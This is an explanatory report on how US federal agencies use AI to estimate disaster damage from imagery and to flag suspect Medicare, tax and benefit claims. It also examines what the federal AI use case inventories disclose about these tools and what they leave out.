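# AI in US federal agencies for disaster damage assessment and fraud detection: where assistance ends and automated decision-making begins

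## How do federal aid and payment decisions work, and where does AI enter?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in two kinds of decision about public money. After a disaster, software estimates building damage from aerial or satellite images, maps, and models of wind and water. In benefit, health and tax programmes, software compares claims, payees and returns with past patterns and official records and flags those that look suspect. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the main user of the damage estimates. The Treasury, the Internal Revenue Service, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) use the software that flags suspect cases. CMS runs Medicare, the health insurance for older and disabled people, and oversees Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes.

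Statutes and regulations give these decisions to officials, and the software has no legal power of its own. But each decision follows a series of smaller steps, and an early sorting step can determine which cases an official ever sees. The White House budget office, OMB, wrote its rules for "high-impact" AI with this problem in mind, and they apply where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people.

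### The disaster chain

Disaster aid starts with the local government counting damaged buildings. The state checks the count and, if the damage looks beyond the state's means, asks FEMA for a joint survey. The *Preliminary Damage Assessment Guide* (FEMA, 2025) has governed these surveys since July 2025. Under the guide, FEMA validates damage that others have identified and does not look for more. Its staff must confirm damage visually and review documents before the damage counts as validated, but they may do this from a desk with photographs, annotated maps and invoices.

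Surveyors classify each home as affected, minor, major or destroyed. In the pocket version for field teams, FEMA (2025) adds that the teams do not determine eligibility during the survey.

FEMA can use software to estimate damage before anyone visits the area. HAZUS, its modelling program, estimates losses from floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and tsunamis, and FEMA considers it most useful in large events, when survey teams cannot reach the whole area. The guide also allows "advanced analytics" that find and categorise damaged structures in images. The rule on visual confirmation still requires a person to look, but someone working from a desk may be looking at the same photograph that the software has already labelled, which is a weaker check than a visit.

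The governor uses the survey to support a request to the President, and a tribal nation can make its own request. FEMA's regional administrator writes a recommendation, headquarters adds its own, and the President decides, at his sole discretion according to FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, likewise says in *Disaster Assistance* (May 2025) that FEMA weighs a request for household aid against factors such as uninsured home losses, and the President declares the disaster or denies the request. The damage figures inform these decisions without binding anyone. After an obvious catastrophe, the governor may ask before the survey is complete, and the declaration can include household aid immediately if the damage to homes is overwhelming. A governor whose request is denied has 30 days to appeal.

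When a disaster declaration covers households, FEMA offers Individual Assistance to people whose insurance does not cover their losses. In an August bulletin, FEMA (2025) reminded survivors to file insurance claims first, since the aid cannot duplicate insurance money. During intake, applicants may have to rate their own damage. The *FEMA Damage Assessment Guide* (2024), from the non-profit SBP, lists the options, which range from minor damage in a home that is still liveable to complete destruction. FEMA uses the answers to triage on-site inspections.

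Triage of this kind can affect whether a household gets an inspection. Under an earlier policy, set out in FEMA's *Individual and Households Program Remote Inspections*, applicants who reported minimal damage and could live at home did not automatically get one. They got a letter telling them to phone if they later found significant damage. FEMA had not refused these applicants anything, but a household that missed the letter or did not know about damage behind its walls would never have been inspected. FEMA also once used applicants' self-assessments in its inspection process. It later stopped, but officials told GAO that they could still use the policy, and GAO wanted evidence that it accurately identifies eligible households.

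Another automated check verifies identity. According to FEMA's *National Emergency Management Information System Individual Assistance Web-based and Client-based Modules*, a privacy assessment from about 2012, the check marked each registration "pass" or "fail", and staff reviewed the fails by hand.

Inspectors then record the damage, but FEMA tells applicants that inspectors do not decide eligibility or the size of the grant. According to a FEMA fact sheet, the information they collect is only one of several criteria, and households that qualify should hear within 7 to 10 days of the visit. FEMA has used software to check inspectors as well as applicants. HSToday, a homeland security news outlet, reported GAO's finding that a change in inspection policy forced contractors to check records by hand and led FEMA to remove software that validated inspections automatically. One contractor told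 GAO that it needed about 35 staff to review the work of 100 inspectors, where 10 had been enough before.

FEMA makes the eligibility decision and sends it by letter. It is harder to establish how much of that decision a person makes. *Presentation Work Packet*, a set of training slides for helpline staff, describes each case as moving like a work order through FEMA's case system, where it is processed by a mix of automated and manual decisions. The slides are weak evidence because they are an informal teaching aid of unclear authorship, and they do not identify which decisions are automated.

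For disasters declared since October 2024, FEMA can give a household up to $43,600 for housing and the same amount again for other needs, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (April 2026). After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and the Los Angeles wildfires and Texas floods in 2025, FEMA received about 2.88 million applications and gave housing or other aid to about 1.16 million applicants, or 40%. For the wildfires alone, the share was 13%. The rest were not all refusals, because some applicants had insurance that covered the loss, and GAO pointed out in 2020 that an "ineligible" letter may only mean that FEMA needs more information.

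A household can appeal any eligibility determination under the programme (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) within 60 days of the letter (FEMA, 2022). An older version of the same rule in the Code gives the agency 90 days to answer and makes its answer final. So an official makes the final decision only if the household appeals.

### The payment chain

Medicare is the clearest case of the second chain because one agency, CMS, runs nearly all of it. Kim Brandt, the chief operating officer of CMS, described it to a House subcommittee in March 2026. HHS, the health department that includes CMS, has published the testimony.

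Providers such as doctors, hospices and equipment suppliers must first enrol, and nearly 3 million have done so. CMS checks licences and ownership, visits sites without warning, and takes fingerprints from providers it rates as high risk. A system called Advanced Provider Screening checks providers against criminal and licensing records and raises alerts. CMS has the authority to admit a provider or revoke its enrolment, and it revoked 5,586 enrolments in 2025.

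An enrolled provider treats a patient and submits a claim. Some items need CMS's approval in advance, and in 2025 CMS denied 122,658 claims that had not passed those checks. Other claims go through the Fraud Prevention System, which analyses millions of them a day and flags unusual patterns such as a sudden jump in billing or an improbable combination of services. CMS also places whole groups of providers under prepayment review, in which reviewers examine the medical records before CMS pays. By the end of 2025, it had reviewed 817 hospices this way and revoked the enrolment of 181.

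At the payment step, CMS can pay the claim, deny it, or temporarily suspend payments to the provider while it investigates suspected fraud. Suspensions reached $5.7 billion in 2025. Brandt credited analytics together with other agencies and law enforcement, so the figure does not show how much the software contributed. She also did not explain how much human review occurs between a flag and a suspension, which matters more than any other detail in the chain for determining the software's role.

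People investigate suspected fraud. Analysts, investigators, lawyers and health policy experts work together at CMS's Fraud Defense Operations Center, which in 2025 sent law enforcement 372 referrals covering $3.7 billion in billing. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the courts decide guilt. Recovery comes last, and CMS would like to need it less often. Under what officials call "pay and chase", the government pays first and pursues the money after an investigation finds the payment fraudulent. A provider can contest a denied claim or a revocation through administrative appeals, but it has weaker rights against a suspension because a suspension is supposed to be provisional.

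Other programmes follow much the same order, with different offices at each step. The Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies compare payees with central records such as the Social Security Administration's file of deaths. This check is a lookup and involves no prediction, but it can stop a payment just as effectively, and a wrong entry in the file does the same harm as a wrong prediction.

### Fraud, waste and improper payment

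Officials often group "fraud, waste and abuse" together, but the terms mean different things. Fraud is deliberate deception to get money, such as billing Medicare for a wheelchair that the supplier never delivered. Establishing fraud requires proof of intent, which software cannot supply. An improper payment is one that the government should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, whether or not anyone meant to cheat. If CMS had paid the 122,658 claims that failed its approval checks, many of those payments would have been improper, even if few of the providers had committed fraud.

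Waste is spending that buys nothing useful. According to Brandt's testimony, in an average month of 2024, 1.2 million people were enrolled in Medicaid or the related children's programme in two or more states, and 1.6 million had that coverage and a subsidised insurance plan at the same time. CMS estimates that these overlaps may have wasted $14 billion a year. A family that moves from Ohio to Texas and never tells the first state can be counted among them without having lied. A payment for someone no longer eligible is both wasteful and improper. Whether a flag is correct therefore depends on what the system is meant to detect, and a system that finds many improper payments may still be poor at detecting fraud.

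### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of the predictive software in the payment chain works by scoring. It gives each case a risk score, a number for how closely the case resembles earlier fraud or how far it departs from ordinary billing. Staff choose a threshold, and the system puts a flag on every case that scores above it. A flag on something legitimate is a false positive. A fraudulent case that scores below the threshold is a false negative. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

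precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Precision can be low even when the software seems accurate, because fraud is rare among the cases it scores. If a million claims include 1,000 fraudulent ones, and the software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and only 1% of the honest ones, it produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, a precision of about 8%. If the threshold is raised until the software flags half of the fraudulent claims and one honest claim in 2,000, it produces about 500 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. Precision rises to 50%, but the software misses 500 fraudulent claims instead of 100. Because no threshold removes both kinds of error, choosing one is a policy decision about who should bear the mistakes, even if a technician makes it.

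A real case shows why precision is hard to measure. States working with CMS reviewed 300 Medicare providers already under suspicion and found that 32 of them, about 11%, each had more than $2 million in unreported earnings. The other 268 may have hidden smaller sums, cheated in a way that a tax review would not find, or done nothing wrong. The list's precision is therefore unknown, because the 11% counts only what one kind of check found.

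The same terms apply to damage estimates. Software makes a false positive when it labels an intact house "destroyed" and a false negative when it labels a flooded house intact. In fraud detection, a false positive makes an honest person wait for money or lose it, while in damage assessment a false negative has that effect.

### Four degrees of automation

Many of the tools in these two chains are not AI in any strong sense, and some are formulas or lookups. How much a tool decides depends less on its technique than on what happens after it produces an output, and the cases fall into four degrees.

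1. The tool supplies information. FEMA's south-eastern regional office gives emergency managers storm-surge models, wind maps and before-and-after images through a shared online map, as FEMA's *Navigating Disaster* (2025) sets out. Officials draw their own conclusions from them.
2. The tool ranks cases. FEMA's Prioritizing Operations Support Tool combines hazard and vulnerability data for each cell of a map grid and weights the result by the number of homes there. Managers can send resources to the high-scoring cells first, and people in low-scoring cells may wait longer.
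3. The tool recommends an outcome. FEMA's Substantial Damage Estimator compares a building's damage with its value before the disaster. At 50% or more the building counts as substantially damaged, and rebuilding it must then meet flood insurance standards. The tool proposes the answer for each building, and a local official adopts it or does not.
4. The tool acts unless someone intervenes. From January 2027, states must compare their Medicaid rolls with the federal death file at least every quarter and treat a match as fact. After notice and the offer of a hearing, they must remove the person without asking the household for anything more. Someone alive whom the file lists as dead keeps coverage only by objecting.

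A single system can operate at two degrees at once. When an applicant failed FEMA's identity check, a staff member reviewed the result and could overrule it, but the privacy assessment describes no such review for applicants who passed. The Fraud Prevention System could fall at the second or third degree, depending on whether investigators use a flag to decide which cases to review first or as a reason to suspend payments. It would move to the fourth if CMS let a flag hold a payment until someone released it, which could be done without changing the scoring model.

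## What do the federal inventories of AI use show, and what do they leave out?

The main public source for placing a federal tool among these four degrees is the AI use case inventory, a list of AI uses that most federal agencies must publish each year. OMB merges the agencies' lists into one file, and the 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. The file shows fairly well which agencies are trying AI and for what purposes, but it rarely shows how much a decision depends on the software.

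### The duty to publish

In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which told agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except those that were classified or sensitive. Congress wrote this duty into law two years later with the Advancing American AI Act, which requires agencies to keep an inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public.

Yearly instructions set the details of the inventories. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Federal Chief Information Officers Council, a body of the agencies' technology heads, released the first instructions in October 2021 and updated them in 2023. In August 2024, the Biden administration issued a more detailed set, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). Agencies now had to mark uses that affected people's rights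 or safety. OMB also published the combined data on the code-sharing site GitHub for the first time. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) contains the raw files for 2023 and 2024 and a dictionary of the fields.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the inventories. OMB's policy memorandum of April 2025 merged the two risk labels into one, "high-impact". OMB did not publish the instructions for the 2025 round, but FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, obtained an internal version and described it in *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The 43-day government shutdown that autumn ran past the original deadlines. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their lists and until 28 January 2026 to post them. The combined file followed in April 2026.

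### What an entry contains

The instructions define a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI for its work. An entry therefore describes a purpose, and one model used for three purposes can have three entries.

Each entry names the use and the agency and office responsible. The agency picks from menus to indicate the stage of development, the topic, the type of AI, and whether the use is high-impact. It describes the problem, the expected benefits, the system's outputs, and the data used for the model in its own words. Other fields cover the supplier, the start date, personal information, and any demographic variables the model uses. The agency must also link to the privacy assessment and the source code if they are public.

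Agencies fill in nine more fields for each use that is both deployed and high-impact. They report whether they tested the system before deployment, assessed its impact, obtained an independent review, monitor the results and train the operators. They also report whether the system has a fail-safe and whether people can appeal. They choose eight of the answers from menus, including the one on how they consulted users and the public, and describe only the possible harms in their own words.

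The inventories have no field for an error rate, the number of people affected, the score at which the system raises a flag, or what staff must do with the output. An agency could accurately describe a fraud tool's output as "a risk score for each claim" without disclosing whether a high score leads to a phone call or a stopped payment. The label "high-impact" gives some indication of how the output is used, since it depends on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, but agencies apply the label to their own systems.

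Sanders and Schneier (2026) found in a Guardian article, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, that most of the inventory's written descriptions are a single sentence and few are longer than a paragraph. They contrasted the inventory with a 2016 French law that requires agencies to notify people affected by automated decisions and let them appeal to a human reviewer. The American inventory is a list for the general public, and a household or clinic cannot learn from it whether a particular tool handled its case.

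### Why the growth figures differ

| Edition | Entries | Entries with a higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 700 | no comparable label |
| 2024, as first published | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, as updated | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 |

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase in the 2025 inventory at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. Both percentages are calculated correctly, but from different 2024 totals. GovExec started from 1,757, the number in the first 2024 list. The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory*, current to 16 December 2024, also gives a total of over 1,700. Several agencies had missed the deadline, and FedScoop reported that OMB's updated list reached 2,133. The larger total is the better starting point because it includes the late agencies.

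The higher-risk counts are harder to compare because the Trump administration changed both the label and the test for applying it. The share of uses in the higher-risk category fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number in that category rose.

### How much of the growth is real?

NASA reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had started listing research and development projects it had previously left out.

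This was not the first large change in NASA's count. NASA submitted more than 300 uses for an earlier GAO audit of fiscal 2022, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. Its count was 33 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The Department of Energy's count fell from 178 to 79 in 2024, and then rose to 340. Officials at both agencies told GAO that the 2024 drops came from a clarified definition of research and development.

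| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 157 | 271 | 447 |
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| Energy | 178 | 79 | 340 |
| Homeland Security | 41 | 183 | 238 |

Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 51%, from 2,115 entries to 3,186. Without NASA and the Department of Energy, it would have grown by about 40%. Some of that growth also comes from better reporting. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted nine agencies that reported for the first time in 2025. Its paper *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes the growth partly to clearer instructions and partly, in all likelihood, to wider use.

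Other figures give stronger evidence of real growth. GAO found that 11 agencies reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. A change in definitions is unlikely to explain much of that increase, because generative tools only became widely available to the public in late 2022. Agencies told GAO that they had about 200 AI uses in operation in fiscal 2022, and the 2025 file lists 1,040 as deployed.

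That last figure is from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of OMB's file. It lists 1,479 entries in pre-deployment, 1,040 deployed, 440 in pilot and 314 retired. These total 3,273 of the 3,611 entries. Agencies probably gave no stage for the other 338. Brookings calculated that nearly 60% of uses were in pilot or pre-deployment "where deployment information is available". The 1,919 entries in those two stages are 59% of 3,273 but 53% of 3,611, so Brookings seems to have excluded the same 338.

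Fewer than a third of the entries describe AI that an agency has fully put into use. The total also includes tools that agencies have abandoned, because OMB requires agencies to list a retired use for one more year.

Five agencies account for just over half of the entries in the file. Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, followed by Justice with 114 and Homeland Security with 55. Many of these uses have nothing to do with public money. GovExec's examples from Veterans Affairs include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres.

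### What the rules exclude

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Basic and applied research is also generally exempt. However, an agency must list a research project if the project aims to build a tool for the agency's own use, if the agency has agreed to put the system into operation, or if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. A trial of a new fraud model on live benefit claims should therefore appear in the inventory, even if the agency regards it as research.

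Agencies report ordinary commercial tools in bulk. The instructions list 20 common uses, such as sorting email, drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. An agency can certify each use once for all its offices. The Environmental Protection Agency posts a separate file of these uses beside its main list in *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

Bulk reporting spares agencies thousands of trivial entries, but some of the uses it covers come close to casework. An employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a long medical file or draft a letter refusing aid could be using AI in a way that qualifies for bulk reporting. OMB requires an individual entry if the use is high-impact, but someone in the agency first has to notice that a general-purpose tool has become part of a decision, and the form gives little help with that.

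Agencies may also withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure. OMB forbids withholding entries merely to hide inefficiency, error or embarrassment, and if only some details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest. AI Analytics found 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA. That count covers only withheld entries that left a trace in the file. The number that agencies removed entirely is unknown.

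Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, which set out in 2025 to use modern technology to find waste, fraud and abuse.

The number of entries also does not equal the number of systems. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* combines some entries when several of the department's offices use the same commercial tool for the same purpose. The government-wide file is current only as of its last update. The Environmental Protection Agency released its 2025 list on 10 February 2026 and posted a revised version on 4 May, three weeks after OMB last updated the government-wide file. Several agencies amended their lists around an April 2026 deadline for safeguards, in some cases to remove the high-impact label.

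### GAO's audit and what agencies have fixed

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the early inventories at 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not listing a use's stage of development, and two agencies had listed tools that they later decided were not AI.

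GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in the audit. Fifteen were to correct an agency's inventory, and the others covered matters such as AI staffing and plans for regulating AI. By August 2024 GAO had closed four recommendations, none of them about inventories. It closed one of the four because Biden's AI order had met the requirement, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

GAO's notes on the 15 inventory recommendations show slow progress. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted their 2023 inventories as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that information was still missing. The Department of Transportation had followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy.

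The format has improved since then. Agencies now fill in much the same fields, and OMB publishes the results in one place. In its 2025 report, GAO checked 11 agencies' lists for problems such as duplicates and missing entries, and judged them reliable enough for a general overview of the number and type of uses. That does not establish that any single entry is accurate.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory still lack some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics reports that, for each safeguard, about 71% of high-impact entries have no answer, but its percentage includes pilots and planned systems, which do not have to answer. The Brookings figure is therefore a fairer measure of whether agencies complied, although it counts an entry as incomplete even if only one field is blank.

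Of the 445 high-impact entries, 317 do not answer the question about appeals. Among the rest, 16 report an established appeal process, 78 report one in progress, and 34 treat the question as not applicable. People may still be able to appeal where an entry is blank, since a benefits programme's appeal rights may predate the software by decades, but an applicant cannot find out from the inventory whether those rights exist.

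### Fraud and benefits in the 2025 file

The 2025 form has no topic for fraud. AI Analytics counts 56 entries under benefits processing, 90 under procurement and finance, 150 under service delivery and 285 under law enforcement. A tool that looks for false claims could be listed under any of the four, and many entries have no topic. Counting fraud tools therefore requires reading the descriptions one by one and deciding which tools qualify, and a one-sentence entry on "anomaly detection" may not give enough detail to tell.

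Agencies that pay benefits disclose unevenly. The Social Security Administration lists 33 uses, of which Brookings places 17 in service delivery and benefits processing, and it labels nine of the 33 high-impact. Health and Human Services, the parent department of CMS, has the longest list in government, with 447 uses, but labels only two high-impact. It therefore had to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals for at most two uses. The public can expect to learn little from the inventory about safeguards for the software that screens Medicare claims.

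The Department of Homeland Security's inventory includes FEMA's uses of AI. This section does not draw on FEMA's entries, so it leaves open how many concern damage assessment.

The counts of AI uses in tax administration do not agree. Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. OMB's file lists only 129 for all of Treasury, which includes the IRS. Some of the difference may come from uses that the IRS reports in bulk or keeps from the public. But the inspector general also examined five deployed high-impact IRS uses, all of which help the agency select its workload, while OMB's file lists four high-impact uses for all of Treasury. The IRS may have changed a label between the two counts, or an entry may be missing. GAO compared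 the IRS's internal and public lists and recommended a proper quality check on entries and clearer instructions to staff so that none are left out, and the IRS agreed.

Even a complete inventory entry may have little documentation behind it. FedScoop reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the inspector general found no record of data testing for four of the five uses. Staff said they had checked the data, and they may well have, but nobody outside the teams could verify it.

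The clearest case of a fraud tool missing from the public record is at the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms. It published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses but left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, for which the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir in January. The agency's inspector general pointed out the omission in a September advisory, which FedScoop covered in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

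Timing may partly explain why the pilot had no entry, because the agency signed the contract after the December deadline for submissions to OMB. But it posted its list two months after signing, and OMB encourages agencies to keep their lists current. The inspector general also believed that the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. At the time, the agency was planning to expand its work with Palantir.

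### The 2026 round

By early October 2026, neither the instructions for the 2026 inventories nor any agency's list had become public. This does not necessarily mean a delay, since OMB circulated the 2025 instructions internally in June 2025 without publishing them. Agencies are still adding AI uses. FedScoop reported in *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) that the bureau's chief AI officer said in August that it had 139 approved uses, compared with the 50 it had disclosed in January. A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory.

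## How does software estimate disaster damage from images?

A geospatial damage assessment uses imagery, maps and models, rather than site visits, to estimate the damage to each building in a disaster area. FEMA makes one when it expects a request for a disaster declaration, or whenever a state, a local government or one of its regional offices asks. FEMA staff explained this to emergency managers in June 2026, in answers published by NAPSG Foundation (2026), a non-profit for public-safety mapping.

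Before a storm, a national dataset holds the outline of a coastal house's walls. As the storm approaches, hazard models estimate how much wind or water will reach the house. Afterwards, an aircraft, satellite or drone photographs the neighbourhood. An analyst or a program lines up the new picture with an earlier one and with the outline, then gives the house a damage category. Officials see the house as a point on a map.

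FEMA is developing a capability to understand the full extent of a disaster's effects within 72 hours, according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* (2025), an entry in the federal data catalogue. In emailed comments in GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA’s Disaster Response*, agency officials made the more modest claim that the assessments give an initial count of damaged buildings and the severity of the damage within 72 hours. Neither source shows how often FEMA meets the target.

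### The outline of the house

The building outlines come from USA Structures, which the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for FEMA. It covers more than 125 million structures, according to the lab's *Deep learning underlies geographic dataset used in hurricane response*. The project began in 2015 as a map of mobile home parks, which are especially vulnerable in storms. Few datasets at the time showed where the parks were.

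AI did most of the drawing. In the same 2022 account, the laboratory explains that its researchers corrected commercial satellite images for the terrain and sharpened them until each pixel covered about 0.3 metres. They trained a deep learning model, a program that learns patterns from examples, on more than 59,000 marked-up samples, and added local samples for each new state. They then took each building's use from commercial land records. Where no reliable record existed, another model distinguished homes from other structures.

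Mistakes at this stage can affect damage estimates for every later disaster. FEMA officials told GovCIO Media & Research that the dataset shows structures larger than 400 square feet (about 37 square metres), so a small trailer or cabin may have no outline. A house built since the satellite pass will also be missing. In 2022 the Oak Ridge team still listed detecting changes over time as future work.

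### Estimates before the photographs arrive

Hazard models can produce a provisional damage estimate for a house during the storm. Dewberry, an engineering firm that assesses damage for FEMA, described how this works for floods in *How Geospatial Damage Assessments Assist Communities Following a Severe Weather Event* (2017). Its analysts build a depth grid, a map with a water depth in every cell, and update it as rivers crest. They lay the grid over the points that mark buildings and read off the depth at each one. If the grid shows two feet of water at a house whose floor is one foot above the ground, the house has about a foot of water inside. The analysts then check the result against satellite and aerial images.

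FEMA's mapping staff do much the same for storm surge and wind. The flood maps available to them update every hour for current conditions and every six hours for the five-day forecast. In a June 2026 talk included in NAPSG Foundation's *PrepTech Talk Webinar Notes*, Adam Barker of FEMA's Response Geospatial Office distinguished exposure analysis, which lays the hazard over fixed data such as buildings and residents, from impact analysis, which also accounts for protective measures. FEMA usually lacks the data for an impact analysis, so a house on stilts and its neighbour on a concrete slab can get the same result.

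Population figures have a similar weakness because the common datasets leave out tourists. When a storm hits a resort town, a model may count the hotels correctly but miss most of the people in them.

FEMA officials told GovCIO Media & Research that high-resolution aerial images help to "validate or refute" the models and show where to send search teams. NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency, has also reported on a method that uses AI to analyse wind models, flood models and satellite radar together. In a comparison with field data from Hurricane Ian in 2022, the method predicted building damage better than traditional approaches and cut processing time by as much as 83.8%.

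### Lining up the pictures

FEMA collects images from optical and radar satellites, aircraft and drones. It owns no drones, but its analysts will assess footage from local agencies and even videos posted on YouTube by the public. Aerial images are usually the most detailed of the sources that cover large areas. NOAA photographed the Texas floods on 10 July 2025 with each pixel covering 15 to 30 centimetres of ground, so a roof 12 metres across spans 40 to 80 pixels.

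Images taken before and after a storm rarely match exactly, because the camera, angle and position differ. If the later image is ten metres out of place, a program may compare a roof with the neighbour's garden and mark the house as destroyed. *Optimizing Latent Representations for Robust Building Damage Assessment Onboard Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) trains a model to tolerate this mismatch by moving the post-disaster image a random distance of up to 150 pixels in each direction while leaving the building labels where they were. Gençoğlu and Ekenel (2026), in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains*, instead add a component that warps the model's representation of the earlier image to fit the later one.

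Some methods avoid this problem by using only the image taken after the disaster. They still have to place the building outlines correctly, because an outline that is a few metres off includes lawn and road.

### FEMA's categories and the view from above

The software then has to sort the house into a damage category. For the four that FEMA's surveyors use, FEMA's *PDA Pocket Guide* (2025) gives these signs in a conventionally built house:

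| Category | Meaning | Flood sign | Sign of wind or other damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | Non-structural damage; home safe to enter and occupy | Water in the crawl space | A few missing shingles, loose siding |
| Minor | Repairable, non-structural damage | Water below the electrical outlets on the lowest lived-in floor | Lost roof covering, damaged drywall |
| Major | Structural or other significant damage needing extensive repair | Water at or above the outlets | Partial failure of rafters, walls or foundation |
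| Destroyed | Total loss | Water at the ceiling of an above-ground living space | Only the foundation left, or two or more major structural components completely failed |

FEMA has a separate label, "inaccessible", for homes that nobody can check visually because water or debris blocks the way.

Floods are the hardest disasters to assess from overhead images because most signs of flood damage are indoors, and a flooded house can have an undamaged roof. FEMA rates the damage as major when water reaches the electrical outlets, often only about a foot above the floor. It can also give that rating to a house with less water if the flood lasted long, carried sewage or reached the furnace. Under FEMA's *Individual Assistance Damage Matrices*, damage to a manufactured home is minor if the water stays within the floor system and major if it enters the living space. At best, an overhead photograph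 shows that water surrounded the house, and only if the aircraft arrives before the water drains. The rating then depends mostly on a flood-depth model and an estimate of the floor's height, and an error of a few inches in either can change it.

Wind damage is much easier to see from above because wind hits the roof first. Images taken from directly overhead can show missing roof covering and open holes, but they show little of the walls. They may not show whether the rafters under a stripped patch have failed, and rafter failure is what separates major damage from minor. They also don't show rooms soaked by rain that came in through the holes.

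Fire damage is easiest to see in images when a house is completely destroyed, since only the foundation remains. *Data Plays Big Role in Government Natural Disaster Response*, from GovCIO Media & Research, describes a mapping tool that used satellite images and AI to separate destroyed homes from standing ones during the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The results were laid over the county's property map so that owners could look up their own plots instead of waiting for an inspector, which might have taken days or weeks. A standing house full of smoke and ash would probably look intact in these images.

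### From pixels to a category

Researchers have not settled on what the software should produce. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, reviewed a decade of work and found that studies defined the task inconsistently. Some programs detect whether a square section of the image contains a damaged building. Others label every pixel, and others find each building and give it one label. For a question about one house, a label per building is most useful, and a program that labels pixels needs an extra step to produce one.

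In the platform described in *HASTE* (2026), an analyst draws shapes on the post-disaster image to mark examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings. The program learns from these shapes and labels the remaining pixels, then lays building outlines over the result and summarises the pixels inside each outline. This requires a rule, such as the share of damaged pixels at which the whole building counts as damaged. Lowering that share would miss fewer damaged buildings but wrongly flag more intact ones, the same trade-off as in setting the threshold for a fraud score.

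Damage categories also vary by source. The xBD benchmark, a widely used collection of satellite images with damage labels, sorts buildings into no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. The European Union's Copernicus programme includes a "possibly damaged" level. FEMA's own definitions are inconsistent. In its flood-insurance workflow, FEMA's south-eastern office defines major damage as 10% to 50% of the building's pre-disaster value. A house that software labels "major" may therefore not meet the definition FEMA's survey teams use.

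Programs can also search for objects other than buildings. Dewberry's *Expediting Geospatial Damage Assessments with Machine Learning Models* describes a model under development that labels pixels as downed trees, roof tarps, debris-filled pools or none of these. Tarps suggest that a neighbourhood may need housing help, downed trees suggest that it may qualify for stump removal, and debris-filled pools suggest that it needs debris equipment. Because a tarp covers the damage beneath it, it is better evidence that a house was damaged than of how severe the damage is.

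Officials can combine these layers or feed them into other models. Esri's *ML Aids Geospatial Assessment for Disaster Response* describes how Dewberry, which used Esri's mapping software, did this after the 2021 Kentucky tornadoes. Dewberry put its building assessments into a model to estimate the amount of debris, then gave the totals to the county to help plan removal.

### Where the training labels come from

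People decide what counts as damage when they label the training images. For its building model, Dewberry gathered images of past hurricanes and tornadoes from several federal agencies, set standard damage categories, and had staff classify the buildings by eye. To train software to find tarps, trees and pools, staff marked thousands of each in images of Hurricane Ida. Developers usually hold back some labelled images to test the finished model.

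A good score on such a test means that the program agrees with a person looking at the same kind of picture, though both may be wrong about the house. If the labeller could not see water damage indoors, the labels omit it and the model cannot learn to detect it. Labellers may also disagree with each other. PreventionWeb's *Imagery interpretation guide* introduces what it calls the first standard method for reading wind damage from drone and satellite images, because accepted methods relied almost entirely on ground access.

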